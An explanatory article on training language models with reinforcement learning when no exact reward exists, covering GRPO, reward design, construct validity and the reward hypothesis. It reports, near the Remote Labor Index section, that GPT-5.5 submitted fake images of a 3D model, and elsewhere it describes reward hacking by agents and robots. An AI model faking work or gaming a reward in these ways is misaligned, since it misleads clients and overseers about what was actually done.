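# Reinforcement learning for subjective goals: training when no clear reward function exists

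## What a reward is and why reinforcement learning needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system makes an attempt, receives a number, called the reward, that grades the attempt, and changes so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Programs have learned to play Go and race simulated cars this way, and developers of language models now use it to improve their models at mathematics, programming and conversation.

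In Go, the reward is easy to compute because a program can determine who won. Nobody has a formula for scoring much of what people want from a language model, such as an engaging conversation, a well-written essay or a good product demo. Training still cannot start without a way to score each attempt. Research on subjective goals is largely about where that score can come from and what happens to a system that learns from a poor one.

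Supervised learning, the other common way to train a neural network, avoids the difficulty because every training example includes the output the system should have produced. A reward carries less information. It scores what the system did without showing what would have been better, so the system has to find better behavior by trial and error.

### Policy, rollout and return

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose what to do next. Each choice is an action, and one complete attempt at the task is a rollout. For a game-playing program, the actions are moves and a rollout is a whole game. For a language model, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) and a rollout is a whole answer.

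Rewards can arrive at any step of a rollout, and their sum is the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definition, which shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the discounted return is higher for the quicker route. Language-model training is often simpler. The policy receives one reward when it finishes its answer and zero at every earlier step, so the return is just that final reward.

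The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

maximise J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, τ for a rollout and R(τ) for its return. E denotes an average, needed because a policy usually acts partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can take this form.

### What the number does in an update

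Training raises J by changing θ in small steps. Policy-gradient methods find the direction of each step from the rollouts themselves, using an identity that Murphy derives in a few lines:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · ∇ log p(τ)]

Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log p(τ) makes rollout τ more probable. The reward affects the update only through the return, which multiplies this gradient. A large positive return moves the policy strongly towards repeating the rollout, a return of zero leaves the policy unchanged, and a negative return moves it away from the rollout.

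Suppose a policy must pick one of three drafts of a product demo, A, B and C. It keeps an internal score h for each draft and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each draft's eʰ by the sum of eʰ over all three. The scores start equal, so each draft has probability 1/3. A viewer gives A a reward of 1, and B and C a reward of 0.

How should the score of a draft change? A small rise in h(a) increases the probability π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and lowers the probability of each other draft b at the rate π(a)π(b). Multiplying each change by the reward of the draft concerned, and adding up, gives the push on the score:

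∂J/∂h(a) = π(a) × (r(a) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy, here 1/3. For A the push is 1/3 × (1 − 1/3), or about +0.22. For B and for C it is 1/3 × (0 − 1/3), or about −0.11. If the scores move by exactly these amounts, the probability of A rises from 33 to 41 per cent, and B and C fall to about 29 per cent each.

Those figures are averages over everything the policy might do. In practice it samples one draft at a time and updates on the result. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the rule for this update. The chosen draft's score changes in proportion to (R − R̄)(1 − π), and every other draft's score changes in proportion to −(R − R̄)π, where R̄ is a running average of past rewards. With R̄ at 1/3, drawing A changes the scores of A, B and C by +0.44, −0.22 and −0.22. Drawing B lowers B's score by 0.22 and raises those of A and C by 0.11 each,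 so B's low reward helps C even though C is no better. Over many draws these chance effects cancel out, leaving the average changes of +0.22, −0.11 and −0.11. This is one reason reinforcement learning needs so many rollouts.

If all three drafts earn the same reward, r(a) − r̄ is zero for each of them and the formula produces no change, whether the viewer loved all three or hated all three. Because the formula uses only each reward's difference from the average, rewards of 101, 100 and 100 have the same effect as 1, 0 and 0.

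A missing reward differs from a reward of zero. If nobody watches draft B, r̄ is undefined, and so is the push on all three drafts. If B deserved a 0, the push on A would be +0.22. If B deserved a 1, A and B would each get +0.11 and C would get −0.22. A programmer who fills the gap with a zero is in effect treating B as bad. Leaving B out avoids that mistake, but then training provides no evidence about whether B was any good.

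### Scoring within a group

The average that the formula subtracts is called a baseline. A single running average works badly as a baseline for a language model, because a reward of 0.5 may be excellent on a hard question but poor on an easy one. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years a standard algorithm for this work, therefore trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward.

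*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative that much current language-model training uses: group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It works as follows. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers. A scorer gives each answer a reward. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

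An answer's advantage replaces R(τ) in the policy-gradient identity, so every token in the answer has the same multiplier. Two mechanisms limit how much the policy changes. Clipping limits the update once a token's probability has moved too far from its value under the policy that generated the answer. A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one it started from.

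If three answers in a group have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.245 (dividing by three, as for a whole population), so the advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The middle answer produces no push, despite its reward of 0.6. Rewards of 9, 6 and 3 would give identical advantages, because only the relative scores within the group matter.

This suits scorers whose scale has no fixed meaning. *DeepSeekMath* makes the point about reward models, which people usually train on comparisons between answers to the same question. But after the division, rewards of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 again become +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so tiny gaps push the policy as hard as wide ones, even if the tiny gaps are noise. Murphy describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because a small standard deviation can make updates unstable on very easy or very hard prompts.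 This variant still removes the general level of the rewards but keeps the size of the gaps, so the first group gets +0.3, 0 and −0.3 and the second gets only +0.01, 0 and −0.01.

When every answer in a group earns the same reward, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes how implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero. A question the policy always gets wrong therefore contributes as little to training as one it always gets right.

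Some experimental evidence suggests this matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to answer questions with a search tool, and compared three rewards. One gave credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, while the other two gave partial credit. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the researchers measured success by exact matches. They suspect that all-or-nothing rewards vary too little within a group, but they did not establish this, and they tested only one model on one training corpus.

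### Four requirements on a usable reward

People often assume that a reward must be a formula, or at least a smooth function that calculus can handle. Neither is true. In the policy-gradient identity the derivative falls on log p(τ), which the policy network supplies, and the reward stands outside it as a plain multiplier. A viewer's mark out of ten will do, and so will a record of whether a program crashed. What training does require is this:

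1. The reward is a number. "The opening drags" may help a human writer, but an update cannot multiply by it.
2. It is available for each rollout that the policy is to learn from, including the dull and broken ones that nobody would choose to review.
3. It is cheap enough to obtain many thousands of times.
4. It is comparable across rollouts, so that a 0.8 reflects a better attempt than a 0.6. If a lenient reviewer marks draft A and a harsh one marks draft B, the difference between their marks may reflect only the reviewers. GRPO needs this comparability only among answers to the same prompt.

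The third requirement is stricter than it sounds. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass through the questions requires about 9.2 million rewards. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 77 working years. DeepSeek used a reward model instead, and the policy's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. Smaller groups are common (Murphy gives eight as a typical size), but training still requires many thousands of scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers in its group.

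A number can meet all four requirements without tracking the goal. The running time of a demo in seconds meets them, for example, but a policy trained on it would learn to produce long demos.

Even in games, designing a reward takes a good deal of human judgement. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, argues that rewards have always come from people, who decide what counts as good behaviour and write it as code. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, and even that relied on a version of the rules that makes the final score computable. For the video game Dota 2, OpenAI's researchers combined many game signals, using weights that expert players helped to choose. When they rewarded only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower. Sony's researchers first rewarded their racing program for progress around the track. If the car ahead was fast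 enough, the program learned to follow it and collect the reward without risking a collision, so they added a reward for overtaking.

### Tasks with and without an exact check

Some tasks have a reward that needs no judgement once a person has set up the check. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) defines verifiable rewards as those that a deterministic procedure can compute from the output. The usual reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference, apart from formatting, and 0 otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) mentions two other kinds of checker, symbolic verifiers for mathematics and unit tests for code. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs, receives a reward of 1 when the proof checker Lean accepts a proof and 0 otherwise.

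Such rewards satisfy all four requirements and take almost no computation per rollout. They can work even for hard tasks, since a proof that is very hard to find may take a computer only moments to check. However, an all-or-nothing check gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* points out that this encourages a model to guess when it is uncertain.

A task is non-verifiable if no exact check can grade its results, so someone or something has to judge them. Open-ended chat and creative writing are non-verifiable, and so is some work that looks technical. Bansal, Edke and Amer (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied systems that rewrite a customer's question before searching a financial firm's documents. Judging a rewrite takes a specialist, specialists are scarce, and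 a rewrite can be better or worse rather than simply right or wrong. The researchers used a small, fixed amount of expert judgement to produce a score for every rewrite, and combined that score with ordinary measures of search quality. Retrieval improved by up to 6 or 7 per cent, depending on the measure, over training with sparse rewards.

Many tasks have some requirements that a program can check and others that it can't. For example, a program can confirm that a product demo runs without crashing and lasts under three minutes, but not that it is persuasive. *Soft-SVeRL* describes the same problem in instruction following, where a single pass-or-fail mark is too coarse because a response may meet some requirements and miss others.

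Where no exact check applies, developers have several substitutes. They can ask people which of two outputs is better and train a reward model to predict such preferences. They can write the goal as a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model grade each output against it. If a product is already in use, the company can measure what users do, such as how often they reply or come back. Developers can also train the policy to imitate demonstrations by skilled people, which requires no scoring of outputs, although some methods instead infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations. Written comments don't meet the first requirement on their own, but they can guide a revision while something else provides the number. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one such method, Critique-GRPO, among the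 methods it tests. In Critique-GRPO, written critiques guide the policy's second attempt, and the reward comes from a comparison with a strong reference answer.

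## Why "engaging" and "a good demo" resist a formula

A demo's running time would technically work as a reward, but it doesn't measure whether the demo is good. Social scientists have terms for this gap because they often study things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or political ideology. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought those terms to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*.

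A construct is the thing one means to measure. An operationalisation is the rule for turning it into numbers, and construct validity is how well those numbers track the construct. For example, many American school districts operationalise the construct of teacher effectiveness through changes in pupils' test scores. A company might operationalise the construct "engaging" as minutes of use, although people can spend a long time on something that does them no good.

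Even a simple measurement contains error:

measurement = true value + error

Averaging many measurements reduces random errors centred on zero, but not systematic ones. People overstate their height on dating websites, so the average height across a thousand profiles will still be too high. Similarly, showing a demo to more viewers reduces the random error in its score, but can't correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

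Reliability is separate from validity. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable, since his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. A stopwatch reliably measures a demo's length, but length is not a valid measure of the demo's quality.

Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and list several ways to examine it. Content validity concerns whether a measure covers everything relevant to the construct and nothing else. Convergent validity concerns whether it agrees with other trusted measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity concerns whether it is free of unexplained links to different constructs. Predictive validity concerns whether it forecasts things that should go with the construct. Jacobs and Wallach also ask what happens once people start using the measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*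 (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' outputs.

Some American healthcare programmes, for example, offer extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and the software that selects them often uses past cost of care to estimate need. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Only 18 per cent of the patients one model selected were Black. The selection would have gone wrong even if the cost data had been perfectly accurate.

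### Three formulas for a good demo

Suppose a company wants to train a policy that writes and presents product demos. It considers a demo good if suitable customers come away understanding the product and wanting it, though an investor or an engineer might define "good" differently. Here are three formulas the company might try.

| Formula | Bad demo, high score | Good demo, low score |
|---|---|---|
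| Seconds of applause | A flashy show for the company's own staff, who clap for a minute and couldn't explain the product | A clear walkthrough for six hospital buyers on a video call, all on mute |
| Number of questions | A muddled talk after which forty people ask what the product does | A talk that deals with the obvious questions before anyone raises them |
| Sign-ups within a week | A promise of a feature that doesn't exist; most customers cancel the next month | A talk that convinces a bank whose purchasing process takes half a year |

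The company can improve each formula slightly. It can divide applause by the size of the audience, count only questions that show interest in buying, or count only customers who are still active after 90 days. But deciding which questions show interest brings back human judgement, and the customer count isn't available until three months after the demo.

Adding the three scores together doesn't solve the problem either. A large audience produces more applause, questions and sign-ups, so the three counts will tend to agree even when none of them reflects quality. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security.

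A flawed count can still help compare demos that people made without trying to raise it. Training requires a better count because it pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including the bad demos in the middle column.

### Five obstacles

Quality depends on the audience and the occasion. Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* gives the example of video game characters, who should creep along the edges of buildings in a stealth game but charge through the middle in a game about cyborg warriors. A reward for distance from the nearest wall would need opposite signs in the two games. A formula can include the audience as an input, but then its author has to know what suits each audience.

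Features also interact, so a sum of parts can miss the whole. Suppose a demo can announce its result at the start (x = 1) and can build suspense towards that result (y = 1). Viewers give 8 out of 10 to a demo that does either one, and 3 to a demo that does both or neither. An additive formula has the form

score = c + ax + by

Under this formula, the scores for "both" and "neither" must add up to 2c + a + b, and so must the two scores for doing just one. The viewers' totals are 6 and 16, so no weights can match them. An extra term for the combination would fix this pair, but a demo with 20 such features has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The same difficulty occurs in real work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which had people judge AI agents' attempts at freelance projects, describes 3D views of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. A client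 could not use the set, even though each picture might be acceptable on its own.

People often recognise quality that they cannot define. The Microsoft researchers wanted a character to move as a human player would. They could pick the better of two clips but could not write down what made it better. A viewer who knows at once that a demo drags may not be able to say how many seconds to cut, or where.

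For some goals, feedback comes late and only once. A company demos a new product at its launch, to one audience, and learns months later how well it sold. By then the price, a competitor's announcement and the state of the economy have all affected sales. With no other launch to compare against, the company can't tell how much the demo contributed.

Novelty also wears off. An opening trick that delights people in January may bore them in June, once every competitor has copied it. A formula that matched viewers' opinions in January would then be wrong because those opinions had changed. Jacobs and Wallach note that when repeated measurements disagree, the measure may be faulty, or the construct itself may have changed.

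### What happens when people write the reward

The Microsoft project shows what these obstacles do in practice. The researchers trained an agent to steer around two walls and reach a goal. They first rewarded it for approaching the goal quickly, and it scraped along the walls on the shortest route. They then added a penalty for being close to a wall, which gave a total reward of the form

total = A × style + B × task

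When style had too much weight, the agent stayed too far from the walls, and in one version it went to the point farthest from them and never reached the goal. When style had too little weight, the agent's behavior didn't visibly change. Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021), in *Acting with Style*, the workshop paper on the project, point out that the ratio of A to B means nothing to a game designer and that adjusting it can take weeks of distributed training. Distance from the walls was also only a rough stand-in for the style they wanted, so better weights would not have been enough.

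Their alternative was to train a style reward on a designer's choices between short clips. Fifty comparisons were enough to produce the behaviour they wanted. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers acted as the designer themselves and measured style by the average distance from the nearest wall, the same kind of proxy that had failed before.

They also changed how the two rewards combine. The designer sets a minimum for the task, such as finishing a race level in 30 seconds, and the software puts as much weight on style as that minimum allows. For mixed goals, it seems sensible to set a minimum for the part that can be measured and improve the subjective part within it.

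Hand-written rewards go wrong even when the goal is clear. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people with research experience or in-depth coursework in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students. Each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid containing food and water. The goal was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

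Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A correct answer was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 per cent of participants wrote something more elaborate, usually to guide the agent along the way.

Of the 30 participants, 25 had rewards that worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 had rewards that worked when the food and water were in opposite corners. The other 16 (53 per cent) had written a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

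For example, the best policy under one participant's reward is to drink forever, even though the reward seems to rank situations reasonably. It gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects about 0.3 at almost every step. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only about a 39 per cent chance of arriving before it gets thirsty, and it receives −1 for each step when it is both hungry and thirsty.

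Most participants (83 per cent) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, while only 30 per cent mentioned that the algorithm adds rewards up over time. Trial and error did not reliably help. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had also tried a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

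This was one toy task and many of the participants were students, so the exact percentages may not carry over. But trial and error is also common among professionals. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had used it to design their latest reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process had used it too.

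Language models can also write rewards, but these are sometimes flawed. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) examined two systems that do this, Eureka and URDP, on 20 robot manipulation tasks. Of Eureka's rewards, 21.2 per cent gave no useful signal and 10.4 per cent let the robot score highly while failing the task. URDP's figures were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, gathered in the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as a full statement of the goal. The grid study fits that view, since most rewards worked in the easy layouts and many failed in the hard ones. But Booth and colleagues could identify the failures only because they had an exact measure of success, and someone writing a formula for "engaging" has no such measure.

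### Cheap, repeatable attempts

Even if a live demo could be scored perfectly, it would still be hard to practise at scale. In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that "grindability", the ability to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, "is just as important as verifiability". A thousand coding agents can each work on an identical copy of a program. Ordering an item from a website is just as easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its real checkout page. Developers have to build copies of such sites first, which takes a lot of labour.

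Patel thinks this helps explain why AI progress on using computers had lagged behind progress on coding. His argument is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result, and he mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data. Court cases, elections and new businesses illustrate his point more clearly. Each attempt happens in the real world, the result may take months or years, and nobody can restore the starting conditions to try a different move.

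No exact test can score a live demo, and no one can reset its audience, so GRPO's within-group comparisons are hard to make fairly. If eight audiences each see a different version, their scores reflect the audiences as well as the demos. An audience that sees all eight already knows the product by the second demo. Recording the demos helps because a company can show each version to many randomly chosen viewers and average out their differences. But each score still takes viewers' time, and a recorded demo is a different task from a live one.

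### What human judges can measure

Subjective quality can still be measured. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and game development. Mazeika and colleagues had human judges compare each AI agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three judges assessed each piece, and the majority decided. The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics, but found a piece of design work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

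The judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, though glaring errors in much of the AI work made many decisions easy. The index also leaves out some of the hardest cases, including work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring.

Each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average, which is practical for a test but far too slow for a training run that needs millions of rewards. AI judges were not yet an adequate replacement in mid-2026. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests by the index's makers, AI judges ranked the agents roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model.

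The best agent on the index completed 2.5 per cent of projects to a professional standard in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. AI systems can evidently get much better at work that only people can judge reliably.

The scores do not show how much of the gain came from training, or which kind of training produced it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, agents in the mid-2026 set-up had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work before they revised it. One of the 2025 set-ups had a default limit of one hour. Larger networks, training on checkable tasks and rewards based on human judgement could each have improved the models as well.

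## Which goals a reward can express

People may struggle to write a reward for a goal such as "engaging" because they are bad at finding the right one, or because no right one exists. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a suitable reward always exists. His reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time.

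The reward hypothesis would be false if there were even one goal that no reward function could express. For such a goal, every reward function would give some behaviour a higher total reward than another behaviour that serves the goal better. A designer's failure to find a good reward function doesn't refute the hypothesis, because one may still exist.

Whether the hypothesis holds depends largely on what it means to express a goal. If the goal is one particular policy, with one correct action in every state (the situation the policy faces when it acts), the hypothesis is trivially true. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the designer can give +1 for the correct action and −1 for any other. But this requires the designer to already know the correct action in every state. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse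 and Abate (2024) mainly use a harder test, in which the reward has to put all policies in the right order. They do so because training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also separate decent policies from poor ones.

### Four conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly which goals pass a test of this kind. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a finite record of what a system observed and did, such as a storytelling chatbot's transcript. Because chance affects what happens, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 70 per cent chance of one transcript and a 30 per cent chance of another. Each policy produces a gamble over histories of a given length, and one policy is better than another if the person prefers its gamble at every length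 beyond some point.

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four conditions on such preferences. The goal of being "engaging" is somewhat hard to reconcile with each of them.

Completeness requires a judgment on every pair of options, either that one is better or that the two are equally good. A reader may be unable to say whether a thriller is more engaging than a history of salt, which is different from finding them equally engaging. If they were equal, a slightly better thriller would win, but the reader may still be unable to choose.

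Transitivity rules out cycles in preferences. If a reader finds a thriller more engaging than a comedy, and the comedy more engaging than a history, they must also find the thriller more engaging than the history. One reader's considered judgements will probably be transitive, but majority votes among several readers can form a cycle even when each reader's preferences don't.

Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. If a reader prefers a thriller to a comedy, she should also prefer a coin flip between the thriller and a poem to a coin flip between the comedy and the same poem. A common kind of business goal violates this requirement, such as a company wanting its stories to be as engaging as possible, provided that no more than 10 per cent of readers complain.

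| Stories | Engagement | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10% |
| B | 8 | 16% |
| C | 4 | 2% |
| Half A, half C | 4.5 | 6% |
| Half B, half C | 6 | 9% |

The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. When A and B are each mixed equally with C, both mixtures meet the limit, and the company prefers the one containing B because it is more engaging. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with a limit on an average can violate both independence and continuity.

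Continuity requires that if a reader ranks three stories best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middling one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies the case where this fails because one outcome is infinitely bad. For example, a company might hold that any chance of a story leading a vulnerable reader to self-harm is worse than the dullest safe story. No gamble between an engaging story and one that leads to self-harm would then be exactly as good as the dull one. The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that preferences which meet the other three conditions can still be represented numerically, but may need a list of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. Safety would come first, and engagement would matter only between policies with exactly equal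 risk. Few companies can really hold this preference, since releasing a chatbot means accepting some risk.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, if a person's preferences meet all four conditions, then every history h has a number u(h), its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Conversely, preferences that rank gambles by average utility meet all four conditions.

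The standard proof assigns the best story a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of any other story, it considers gambles that yield either the best story or the worst. The story's utility is the chance of the best story at which the reader finds the gamble exactly as good as the story itself. If that chance is 70 per cent, the utility is 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the preferences unchanged. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore argue that a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences that the whole set of rewards produces.

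### A reward that depends on the whole history

The four conditions are already enough to guarantee a reward, as long as it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a new step t after a history h as the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t means the history h followed by t. If a story's utility is 0 before it starts, 2 after the first scene and 9 after the second, the two rewards are 2 and 7. They add up to 9, the utility of the whole story. The intermediate values cancel for a story of any length, so maximising the expected sum of rewards is the same as maximising expected utility.

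An engaging story needs a reward of this kind because the worth of a scene depends on what came before it. Suppose a two-scene mystery opens either with a clue or with a walk in the garden, and each opening has a utility of 2 on its own. The second scene is either the butler's confession or a quiet dinner. A reader's utilities for the four complete stories are:

| Opening | Ends with confession | Ends with dinner |
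|---|---|---|
| Clue | 9 | 3 |
| Garden walk | 4 | 5 |

The confession earns a reward of 7 after the clue, because it resolves the clue, but only 2 after the garden walk, because nothing has led up to it. A scorer who sees only the confession cannot know which reward to give.

Bowling and colleagues note that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the complete history, which a real scorer may not be able to do. This requirement is easy to meet for a single answer from a language model, because the scorer can read the whole answer before giving its one reward. It is harder to meet when a trainer wants to reward a novel scene by scene, or when a joke is stale because the chatbot told it to the same user last week.

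### When the latest step is enough

Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. For every step t there must be a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two gambles over histories A and B, the person is indifferent between these two mixtures:

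- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise A

If γ(t) = 1 and a coin flip decides which of two stories a reader gets, the condition requires her not to care which story has an extra scene added at the front, even if she likes one story far more. In general, putting t in front of two continuations must multiply the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), which can weaken or remove the preference but never reverse it.

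By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for each step such that the utilities satisfy

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main step of the proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of the step t alone. Now apply the fifth condition to a history h and the empty history. The two mixtures must have equal average utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

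u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the formula. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean. The discount can vary from step to step, so the result covers several familiar objectives. A discount of 1 everywhere gives a plain sum, a constant below 1 gives the ordinary discounted return, and a discount of 0 cuts off everything that follows.

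The mystery fails the fifth condition. The confession is worth 6 more than the dinner after the clue, but 1 less after the garden walk. Under the formula, each difference would have to equal a discount multiplied by the same quantity, u(confession) − u(dinner). Discounts cannot be negative, so no choice of scene-by-scene rewards can give the two differences opposite signs.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how the reward becomes simpler as preferences ignore more of the past. If the past never changes which continuation is better, each step needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. If the past also never changes how much better one continuation is than another, the multipliers all become 1 and a plain sum of rewards is enough. If only the starting and final states matter, the utility is the final state's score minus the starting state's score. Shakerinava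 and Ravanbakhsh give chess and freestyle swimming as examples of that last case, and figure skating and diving as sports where the whole performance counts. But a skating score could still be a plain sum of marks for each jump. A mystery story is further from a simple reward, because its opening changes which ending is better.

They suggest enlarging the state to include more of the past. In the mystery, adding one fact, whether a clue has appeared, makes the ending easy to score. A novel has many more such facts (who knows what, what the plot has set up, which jokes have already appeared), so the state may have to contain the whole text.

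### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for small tasks that no Markov reward can express. One has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. The two acceptable policies are to take action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse.

If some reward made both of these policies optimal, action 1 and action 2 would be equally good in the first state, and also in the second. An agent could then combine them freely, so choosing the same action twice would also be optimal. The demo in the previous section is hard to score with an additive formula for much the same reason, since it should announce its result early or build suspense but not do both. Another of their examples is an agent on a grid that may move in any direction as long as it always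 moves in the same one.

Some of their counterexamples are less troubling. In one, the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case because the two policies produce identical histories, so there is no basis for preferring either. They do count the two-state task as a failure of the fifth condition, but note that adding memory to the state resolves it.

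Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a task defined by a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. List the acceptable policies and every policy that differs from one of them by a single action in a single state.
2. Calculate how often each policy visits each state, counting later visits for less. A policy's expected return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
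3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every neighbouring policy to have a return lower by at least ε.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, to make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, output the rewards. Otherwise report that none exist.

The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The researchers tested it on 200 random tasks per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although random sets of policies may not closely resemble the goals people have.

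The algorithm would not help much with a goal like telling engaging stories. It requires a complete model of the environment and a list of acceptable policies, and anyone who could list every acceptable way to tell a story would already have solved most of the problem.

### Values without a common scale

A more basic objection concerns completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes can be compared. Anyone who writes a reward function has to assume this. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the assumption in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values that may be incomparable (neither is better, and they are not equal) or incommensurable (no common unit measures both). Happiness and justice might be an example, as might a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Similarly, a stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but not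 greater in general. They do not reject rewards for this reason, but they want researchers to notice the assumption and consider other ways of describing goals.

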